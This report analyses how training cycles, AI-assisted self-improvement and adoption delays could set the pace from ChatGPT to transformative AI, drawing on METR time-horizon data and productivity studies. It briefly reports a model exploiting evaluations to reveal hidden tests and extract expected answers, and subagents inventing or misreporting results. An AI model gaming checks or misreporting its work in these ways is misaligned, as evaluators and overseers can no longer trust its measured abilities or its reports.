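# From an unreliable chat model to transformative technology: how training cycles, self-improvement and adoption delays set the pace

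## What has to happen between a chat model and transformative technology

Artificial intelligence (AI) models can do a great many things but get a good number of them wrong. Much of the argument about how soon AI could change the world is about how long it would take to get from such a model to technology, developed by AI or with its help, that matters as much as steam power and the factory did. People who have thought hard about this disagree over whether it would take months or decades. The answer matters in practice because governments and companies have only that long to prepare whatever they want to have ready when the technology arrives.

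On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions in fluent prose and can write and correct computer code. An article in Communications of the ACM reported that more than a million people tried it within a few days, and that it made all the same kinds of mistakes as its predecessors. For example, it could not reliably count to four. OpenAI (2022) had warned in its launch post of "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and given three reasons why they were hard to remove. The training procedure had no source of truth to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. Answers written by people were also a flawed guide, because the ideal answer depends on the information the model has, which differs from what the human writer knows.

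Such errors are a nuisance in casual use but more serious in research. MIT Technology Review (2022) described a demonstration in which John Schulman, an OpenAI researcher, got ChatGPT to write about DALL-E, the company's image generator. ChatGPT assigned DALL-E to the wrong family of models, then corrected itself after Schulman typed that he had read otherwise. The correction worked because he already knew the answer, whereas research consists largely of questions that nobody can answer yet.

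By the end of 2022 there was an impressive but unreliable chat model. If better models followed, and one became good enough to help build its successors, how long would it take for the world to look different?

### What counts as transformative

The usual name for what lies at the far end is transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky defined it in 2016 for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or the industrial revolution. That leaves a great deal to judgment, so he added a longer version, which any one of these would satisfy:

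- AI systems able to do everything that human scientists do, without human help, in developing a technology that later gets the main credit for such a transition;
- AI systems able to do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human staff, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages;
- an AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

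Most readers underestimated how large a change "transformative AI" meant. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, blamed the popular phrase "4th industrial revolution", which typically denotes a far milder change. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change that followed the first industrial revolution dwarfs everything else on the charts, including the Black Death and both world wars. The comparison still doesn't help much in judging a particular advance. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), objected that it remains far from obvious what it would mean for an advance in AI to cause change on that scale.

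Karnofsky's two versions of the definition also imply different end points for a timeline. The short version refers to a transition in the world. The clauses about scientists and jobs refer to what AI systems are able to do, so a company could satisfy the jobs clause on the day it finished a model, years before anyone's wages changed. Muehlhauser similarly cautioned that Open Philanthropy's forecasts concerned the chance that an impact of this size would be more or less locked in by a given year, though the impact itself might still be to come. In this report, "transformative AI" means AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, so the timeline runs until that effect occurs and includes the time people and firms take to put a model to use.

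Human-level AI, by contrast, is defined by its abilities: it could perform any intellectual task a human can or, on another definition, carry out most professions as well as a typical person. LessWrong's *Transformative AI*, an entry in a community reference work, also distinguishes terms for what an AI can do from a term for its effect on the world. Transformative AI need not be human-level. Karnofsky's example is a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments to test them, and so speeds up science enormously while lacking many other human abilities.

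Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use "intelligence explosion" to mean a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that squeezes years of advances into months or less. A software intelligence explosion comes from better algorithms, data and code alone, without new hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish this from explosions in which AI also improves the design of chips, or the whole chain that produces them. They argue that these other explosions could still happen if the software kind never started or soon levelled off, though they might begin more gradually.

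An explosion does not guarantee a transformation, or at least not a prompt one. Chan and colleagues take the possibility of an explosion very seriously, but they concede that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time. A transformation could also happen without an explosion, through the steady spread of systems that improve at an ordinary rate.

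### How a developer makes a model and uses it

A chat model is a neural network, a program that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict how a text continues. Developers set the weights by training the model in two stages, rather than writing them by hand.

Pretraining is the longest stage of training. The developer runs the network over an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with what came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For the largest models, this occupies a great many specialised chips, and Chan and colleagues put some current runs at three months or more. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use.

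Post-training turns the base model into a usable assistant. For ChatGPT, human trainers first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model on those. Trainers then ranked alternative answers to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers, and then used reinforcement learning to push the chat model towards answers that score well. It repeated this process several times. The base model, one of the GPT-3.5 series, finished training in early 2022, and most of a year passed before the public saw ChatGPT. This gap shows that a useful product can arrive months after the main training run ends. But OpenAI did not break down those months in its launch post, so they are a poor measure of how long post-training takes.

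Running a copy of a finished model, which is called inference, takes far fewer chips than training it did, so a developer with enough hardware to train a frontier model can run a very large number of copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems matched expert AI researchers at about today's running costs, a single leading developer could have enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

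Those copies would need computing power to test their ideas, since an untested idea for a better training method is worth little. Testing one means training models, usually small ones, and comparing the results. The computing power used for these tests is called experiment compute. It comes from the same stock of chips as the final training run and the running of finished models, so each use limits the other two. A million automated researchers with few chips for tests would spend much of their time waiting to run them.

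### The loop in which AI helps to make its successor

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good gave the standard statement of the idea that machines might take over the design of machines. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people needed to make.

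Good sketched the argument six years before the 1965 paper that writers usually treat as its first statement. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) describes a good enough machine designing an even better one, and uses the word "explosion" for what comes next. No ultraintelligent machine appeared in the twentieth century, although Good had thought it more probable than not that one would, according to organism.earth's collection of quotations from him.

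Most of the later dispute over Good's argument concerns what it leaves out. It gives a reason to expect each machine to design a better one, but no reason to expect the improvements to stay large. If every step brought half the gain of the step before, the total gain would never reach twice the first one. The argument also leaves out the time it takes to build each machine after it has been designed. Good's condition is also stricter than the loop requires. A system that beats people only at AI research would be enough, and one that merely helps with that research already contributes a little to the next improvement.

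Today's models can contribute to self-improvement by helping to build their successors. A model can improve the code that trains the next model, produce data for that training, and run experiments that show which changes help. A 2026 Mint article described the result as version one producing version two, and version two producing version three. Before deep learning, people commonly pictured self-improvement as a program rewriting the inefficient parts of its own source code, and the improved program doing the same again, perhaps within minutes. Today's models are poorly suited to this because their abilities lie in weights produced by training, which neither people nor models can yet read and edit the way a programmer edits code. Each cycle of building a successor costs money and takes time, so time matters more than it did in the earlier picture. One full cycle, after which the better system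 takes over the work, is a generation. The generation time is the calendar time from research through training to the new system's use in research.

Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, and that workforce produces better AI systems. They single out software because a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

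According to the article in Mint, no model could yet build its own successor alone, though large models could build smaller ones unaided and other large ones with human help. An AI may take a good while to learn some of the mundane jobs that remain, such as negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, found that people used "recursive self-improvement" for everything from any feedback at all to fully autonomous growth. They stopped using it as a technical term and ask instead how strong the feedback is. That seems the right approach, since self-improvement is already under way by the loosest definition but has not begun by the strictest.

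### Adding up the time

The whole stretch now divides into parts:

$$T = T_{\text{research}} + (g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n) + D$$

Here $T_{\text{research}}$ is the time until a model is useful for AI research, $g_1$ to $g_n$ are the generation times of the $n$ generations that self-improvement needs, and $D$ is the adoption delay, the time from when a model is good enough for a use to when that use changes output in the world.

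In an invented example, a model becomes useful for research after 12 months, four generations follow at 9 months each, and adoption takes 24 months. The total is 12 + 36 + 24 = 72 months, or six years. Halving the generation time saves 18 months. Cutting it to zero, which is roughly what the old picture of a program rewriting itself assumed, still leaves 36 months. Someone can therefore expect both an extremely fast self-improvement loop and a slow transformation without contradiction.

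The sum is too high, however, because it counts the parts as if each had to finish before the next could start, and research continues while a model trains. Suppose that each 9-month generation consists of 5 months of research, 3 of training and 1 of testing, and that research for the next generation begins as soon as training starts. Each generation then overlaps the next by 4 months, and the three overlaps reduce the total from 72 months to 60. The real reduction is probably smaller, because only the older model is available to help during those 4 months and the training run uses chips that the experiments could have used.

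The models along the way also have effects of their own. A model that falls well short of the last generation may already be good enough for some use that changes an industry, and if that use is important enough nobody has to wait for the later models. Write $D_k$ for the adoption delay of the model that generation $k$ produces, and let it be infinite where the model is too weak to transform anything. The time to transformation is then the smallest value, over all $k$, of

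$$T_{\text{research}} + (g_1 + \dots + g_k) + D_k$$

In the example, a second-generation model that was good enough but took 30 months to spread would get there in 12 + 18 + 30 = 60 months, a year ahead of the fourth-generation model, even without any overlap. Early models also shorten later delays, because a firm that has reorganised its work around one model can switch to a better one fairly easily. Some acceleration also begins before $T_{\text{research}}$ is over, because a model too unreliable to do research by itself can still save a researcher an afternoon of programming.

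### The simplest argument for a slow transition

In the online debates that followed ChatGPT, sceptics of a sudden explosion argued that it would take years to get from a model barely useful for research to one far beyond human researchers, because this requires several generations of models and each frontier model takes months to train. Most of the adoption delay would still come after that.

Against the idea of an explosion within days the argument is strong, because it makes no assumption about how clever the models are. A brilliant model still has to wait for the run that produces its successor. Against an explosion that takes a year or two it is much weaker, because then everything depends on the actual numbers, and on premises that the short version takes for granted:

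1. An unreliable model contributes little, so the loop starts late.
2. A training run will go on taking months, and the rest of the generation cannot shrink enough to matter.
3. Each generation brings a limited gain, so that several are necessary.
4. Every generation needs a new pretraining run. Chan and colleagues mention a way round this, which is to improve the same model again and again through post-training.
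5. Later generations take about as long as earlier ones, even though better researchers are working on them.
6. The world changes only after the last generation, with the whole adoption delay still to come.

Chan and colleagues say we lack direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs would hold progress back. More efficient training would let a developer bring a model to a given level of ability in a shorter run, but they think it is unclear how far runs can be shortened this way.

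Progress could also be slower than these premises imply. Returns to research may diminish, as they have in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, so that the same progress takes more model generations. A shortage of data or of compute for experiments would lengthen the research part of each generation. A few tasks that only people can do would also lengthen it, because the whole generation would have to wait for them.

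## When an unreliable model becomes useful for research

The argument for a slow transition assumes that an unreliable model contributes little to research, so the self-improvement loop starts late. Whether that assumption is true depends more on how much effort it takes to notice the model's errors than on how often it makes them.

Capability is what a model can do at all, even if it succeeds only one time in fifty. Reliability is how often it succeeds at a given kind of task. Usefulness is whether people get more done with the model than without it, after counting the time and money spent on its attempts and on checking them. A model that finds a correct proof once in fifty tries is unreliable, but it is very useful if a program can check each proof in a second. A model that gets 95% of the numbers in a table right may be useless if people have to compile the table again to find the errors.

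### The arithmetic of long tasks

Research takes many steps, and errors accumulate. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and a single bad step ruins the result. Then a task of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. At 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step task succeeds $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Cutting the error rate tenfold in this way also makes the longest task that the model completes half the time about ten times longer, from about 69 steps to about 693.

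In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the same idea to agents, which are models that run in a loop with tools such as a code editor. He measured task length in minutes of human working time instead of steps, and assumed a constant chance of failure in each minute. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. This constant-failure model fitted METR's data on agents roughly as well as METR's own curve did, though Ord did not test the fit formally and left open whether the model holds for other kinds of task.

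In Ord's model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For 90% success the fraction is a seventh, and for 99% it is a seventieth. When Ord wrote, the length of task that the best agents could complete was doubling every seven months. At that rate, they would reach 99% reliability at any given length about four years after reaching 50%. With a doubling time of four months, the lag would be about two years.

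The assumption that one bad step ruins the whole task is too strict, because it leaves no room for recovery. If a model errs on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine in ten of those errors, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error. Its success rate over 100 steps then rises from 37% to 90%, with no gain in first-try accuracy. People may recover from mistakes in a similar way. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also that pooling people of different skill could produce the same pattern.

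### What a cheap check changes

If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, and someone can recognise a success, the first one comes after $1/q$ attempts on average. Write $a$ for the cost of an attempt, $c$ for the cost of checking it and $H$ for the cost of having a researcher do the task by hand. The model pays when

$$\frac{a + c}{q} < H$$

Suppose a task takes a researcher 8 hours. A model succeeds at it one time in ten, and each attempt costs as much as 6 minutes of the researcher's time. If checking each attempt takes 24 minutes, a success costs the equivalent of (0.1 + 0.4)/0.1 = 5 hours of the researcher's time on average, which saves 3 hours. If checking takes 2 hours, the average rises to 21 hours, so using the model is worse than doing the task without it. If an automatic test does the checking at almost no cost, the average falls to 1 hour, and the model would break even with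 only one success in 80 attempts.

Checks in the middle of a task help even more. A model that gets 90% of steps right will complete 100 steps without error about once in 38,000 runs. If each step is checked and the model redoes only the ones that fail, it needs about 111 steps in total, including the repeats.

The $1/q$ rule assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which isn't true of real attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how an agent built on GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, had mixed results on another third, and failed every time on the rest, where trying again doesn't help.

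Checks also let wrong answers through, so a less reliable model needs a better check. Suppose a check passes every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. If the model is right 10% of the time, 31% of the answers that pass are wrong. If it is right 1% of the time, 83% are wrong.

### Why code and mathematics come first

A programmer can run code against a set of tests, and a proof checker can verify every line of a formal proof. These checks can filter a finished model's answers and supply the reward during reinforcement learning. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

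AlphaEvolve, a system from 2025, shows that an unreliable model can be useful when its output is checked well. A language model proposes changes to algorithms and code, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and an evolutionary search builds on the better ones, so it hardly matters if most of the proposals are worthless. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists it among many projects of this type, some of them directly about AI. In one of these, agents searched for ways to train a small language model faster without loss of quality, and reportedly beat the human baseline.

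But even in programming, a check covers only what its author thought of. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent agents' code changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark. Models can also exploit a check. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal one task's hidden tests, and on another task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

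Outside programming, errors can go unseen for longer. Without any error message, an experiment can run perfectly on data too narrow to support its conclusion, or a promising idea can fail a test too small to detect its effect. Newsroom America reports that METR has started to measure work of this kind. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful.

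### How METR measures time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's best-known measure. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the working time of skilled people, that it completes half the time. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the model on each task several times and fits a curve for the chance of success:

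$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The people METR times come to each task with little context, like a freelancer on the first day, so the horizon does not cover everything a professional does in two hours. It also depends heavily on the type of task. METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceive screens poorly.

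The figures below come from a January update by METR (2026), except the last, which comes from a March analysis by METR (2026). The March figure includes a statistical correction that lowered the results of recent models by up to 20%. The Claude models are Anthropic's, and the others are OpenAI's.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
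| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |

In the January data, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The shortest doubling time is based on the fewest models. Estimates for individual models are also uncertain, with a 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 of just under 3 hours to about 12 hours.

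The horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's original figures were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6, they were 12 hours at 50% and a little over one hour at 80%, while Ord's model would predict nearly four hours at 80%. Part of that gap comes from the shape of METR's curve, which predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. Opus 4.6 fails a few of those, and these failures make the whole curve shallower. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over 2 hours. The 50% horizon can therefore fall when performance strictly improves, which is a good reason not to read much into small differences between models.

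In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person 8 hours or more, and none takes more than 30. METR had timed people on 5 of those 31, and researchers estimated the length of the rest. METR's analysis implies that one in five such estimates is wrong by more than a factor of four. A few tasks can therefore change the result substantially. When METR dropped the tasks it had made public, the measured time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to about 7 hours.

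When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

The time a task takes humans is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's public data, found that the two track each other well overall, but the relationship has a notable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. Equal proportional gains in time horizon may therefore not reflect equal gains in ability.

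METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks in an attempt to raise the ceiling on what can be measured. According to Newsroom America, it finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially while judgment lags behind coding. Naam argues more broadly, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that data from inside OpenAI and Google put the horizon on real work far below what the benchmark trends suggest, and that the gap is widening. METR had already warned that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messy ones. The horizons are good evidence that models are improving quickly at checkable tasks, but poor evidence of how long a project anyone could hand over to a model.

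### Whether the tools save time

A direct way to measure a tool's usefulness is to let people use it on some tasks and not on others. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR experiment that did this with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers worked on mature projects they had known for five years on average, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

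They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour, so a model could complete about half of the tasks that take a newcomer an hour and still slow down someone who knew the code. The inequality above suggests one explanation. An expert can work quickly on a familiar project, so $H$ is low, while reading and correcting unfamiliar code is slow.

That result is now out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first (METR, 2026). The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

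METR considers even these figures unreliable and thinks the true saving is probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably kept more people away. Participants who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

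Surveys show much larger gains. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the measure, and their speed by a factor of 3. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial. Participants in that trial mistook a 19% slowdown for a 20% speedup, so self-reports are weak evidence of the size of an effect. Still, the second experiment and the survey both suggest that the tools were saving time by early 2026.

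### Two research questions without an answer key

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on the kind of work that is hardest to check. They gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, allowed it six days on each, and had researchers who wrote the papers review the results. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables no longer resembles what it has seen before. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 to spend on the model, plus credits for GPUs, the chips that ran its experiments.

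The agents handled the engineering well. They searched the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers had to fix only one software bug for them. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents also corrected each other's errors, which makes long tasks possible. In five cases a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, and each time the supervising agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught it.

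Both papers were nevertheless clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, close to the authors' own first ones, but discarded them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. On the personas question, the agent had planned about 40 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. On the other question, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. David Africa, one of the reviewers, observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

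Most of the steps behind these papers had worked, so more reliable steps would not have saved them. The papers failed because of poor judgment about which experiments were worth running and what their results meant. Money was not the obstacle either, since both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software used up the same budget in just over two days and failed in much the same ways.

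A good automatic reviewer might have helped the agents. The one they had was a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished draft. It rejected every version and raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues think its reviews might serve as a training signal, but both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the reviewer would have accepted a good one, and it would be useless as a filter if it rejected everything.

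Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions their own way. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they had publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is near. The researchers also could not test Anthropic's strongest model for this work, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. The scores are low enough that reviewer bias is unlikely to explain them, but they are weak evidence about models a year later.

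### Does reliability have to come first?

According to one argument, a model saves researchers no time until they can trust it. Nobody has the answers to research questions in advance, so a researcher must check everything an unreliable model produces, and on this view checking takes as long as doing the work.

That describes the two rejected papers fairly well, but it is false of research in general, because much of research consists of writing code, running experiments and tuning things that a computer can score. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and objected that the company's argument missed the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reported that by November METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times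 as fast as before, although AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the key stages of training entirely by itself.

A more defensible version of the claim is that unreliable models speed up only the checkable part of research, and the rest then sets the pace. Suppose half of a laboratory's time goes to checkable work and AI makes that half ten times faster. The laboratory's work as a whole becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8 times as fast. Even if the checkable half took no time at all, the whole would only double in speed. On this view, an unreliable model does speed up research, but only up to a limit that can't be raised without better judgment.

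This is a serious reply, and the results of Kirgis and colleagues support it. Its weak point is the assumption that the share is fixed. When building and running an experiment takes little effort, a researcher with enough experiment compute can test ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. Some of the developers in METR's second experiment were already choosing different kinds of task to suit their agents. Kirgis and colleagues also say they do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies depends on open-ended research rather than steady improvement on well-specified measures. If most of it is steady improvement, the ceiling is high.

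The time until a model is useful for research, $T_{\text{research}}$, therefore depends on the task. By the middle of 2026, models were already useful for much of the engineering, but not yet for deciding what to investigate or when to give up on an idea.

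## How long one model generation takes

Once models are useful for research, the speed of the self-improvement loop depends on the generation time, which is the time from the first experiments behind a model until that model is itself used in research. Developers rarely publish this figure, so people who argue about the speed of self-improvement tend to rely on the length of a training run or the gap between public releases, both of which can be misleading.

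A training run is always shorter than a generation, because it is only one part of it. Releases can also be much closer together than the length of a generation, because a developer can work on several models at once. Suppose each model takes 9 months and the developer starts a new one every 3 months. From month 9 onwards, a model comes out every 3 months. But when the first model comes out, two-thirds of the work on the second is already done. The first model can help from the start only with models begun in month 9 or later, and the earliest of those comes out in month 18.

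Public releases can also be further apart than model generations, since a developer's staff can use a model that the public never sees. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was.

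### From the first experiments to first use in research

A model generation begins with experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers design possible improvements, write tests to judge them, build the software to try them at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the ideas that work into a main training run. A failure at any of these steps can delay the rest. OpenAI doesn't say how long this work takes. It is probably the hardest part of a generation to predict, because nobody knows beforehand how many ideas will fail.

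Among OpenAI researchers who ran experiments, the average number per person reached its highest recorded level in August 2026. The records start in January 2025. OpenAI also had considerably more computing power by August 2026, and it is hard to tell whether its researchers were finding improvements sooner or just testing more ideas.

The final training run is a poor guide to how much work comes before it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that GPT-5 used less computing power in its final training than its predecessor GPT-4.5, but probably more in total, including experiments. It put OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. In theory, a company that copies the leaders should need fewer experiments. Epoch AI checked this against the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers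 and found that MiniMax's spending fitted the theory but Z.ai's did not.

Developers also have to collect and prepare data, which they can do while the experiments run. They increasingly use existing models to generate some of it. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) puts the delays in improving AI software, including data generation and fine-tuning, at days to months.

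Pretraining is the longest of these delays. Forethought estimates that it takes about three months for a new frontier model, and Chan and colleagues gave three months or more for some current runs. Post-training is much shorter, so a developer can finish a generation far sooner by improving an existing model than by starting again. Post-training takes longer when it is scaled up, however. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could have scaled it up further for GPT-5, but probably did not want to take the extra time while under pressure from competitors.

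Safety testing comes next, although part of it now happens earlier. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves in an aligned way, meaning that it acts as intended and accepts human oversight. Researchers can start using a model the day it passes, unless the company makes them wait, as Anthropic has done since November 2026.

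Three months of pretraining, an assumed month for post-training and testing, and Anthropic's two-week wait add up to four and a half months, not counting experiments. A generation that includes new pretraining is therefore unlikely to take much less than six months at present, unless most of its research happens while the previous model is still training. A generation that only involves post-training an existing model could take a few weeks.

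### Releases since ChatGPT

OpenAI's release dates show how loosely public releases now follow pretraining. The exact dates from August 2025 onwards come from Epoch AI's list of models that set a new high on its capabilities index, so the table leaves out lesser updates. It also omits GPT-4o and the separate "o" series of reasoning models.

| Model | Released | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 30 November 2022 | Existing base model, post-trained for chat |
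| GPT-4 | March 2023 | New and much larger base model |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | New and much larger base model |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Less pretraining than GPT-4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Unclear |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | Unclear |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | Unclear |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | Unclear |

Almost two years separate GPT-4 from GPT-4.5. The last five models in the table came out 65 days apart on average, and two of them only 28 days apart. OpenAI cannot have fitted a new three-month pretraining run into each of those gaps, so either some of the models share a base or the company had several runs going at once. We can't tell which from the dates alone. Anthropic released models a little more slowly, with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Claude Fable 5 in June.

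Until GPT-5, each GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that another such step would have taken about $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations in pretraining. But GPT-4.5, the last big increase in size, had disappointed many people. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found it worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI made GPT-5 with less pretraining and released it about six months after GPT-4.5.

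### The longest run worth doing

A developer could physically train a model for five years, but a competitor who starts later can buy better chips and overtake it. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a formula for the best length of a run.

Suppose a developer wants as much training as possible for its money by a deadline $T$, and buys its chips when the run starts, at time $S$. An early start leaves more time to train, while a late one gets better chips. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate $g$ a year, the total computing per dollar by the deadline is

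$$F(S) = H_0 e^{gS}(T - S)$$

where $H_0$ is what a dollar buys at time zero. The derivative is

$$\frac{dF}{dS} = H_0 e^{gS}\left[g(T - S) - 1\right]$$

which is zero when $T - S = 1/g$. The best length is therefore $L = 1/g$. For a longer run, waiting a little gains more from better chips than it loses in training time. For a shorter one, the loss of time is greater.

Epoch AI had estimated that computing power per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, so $g = \ln 2 / 2.46 \approx 0.281$ and $L \approx 3.55$ years. Computing per dollar falls fairly slowly on either side of this optimum. By the same formula, a two-year run gets 87% of the maximum and a six-year run 85%, though a one-year run gets only 58%.

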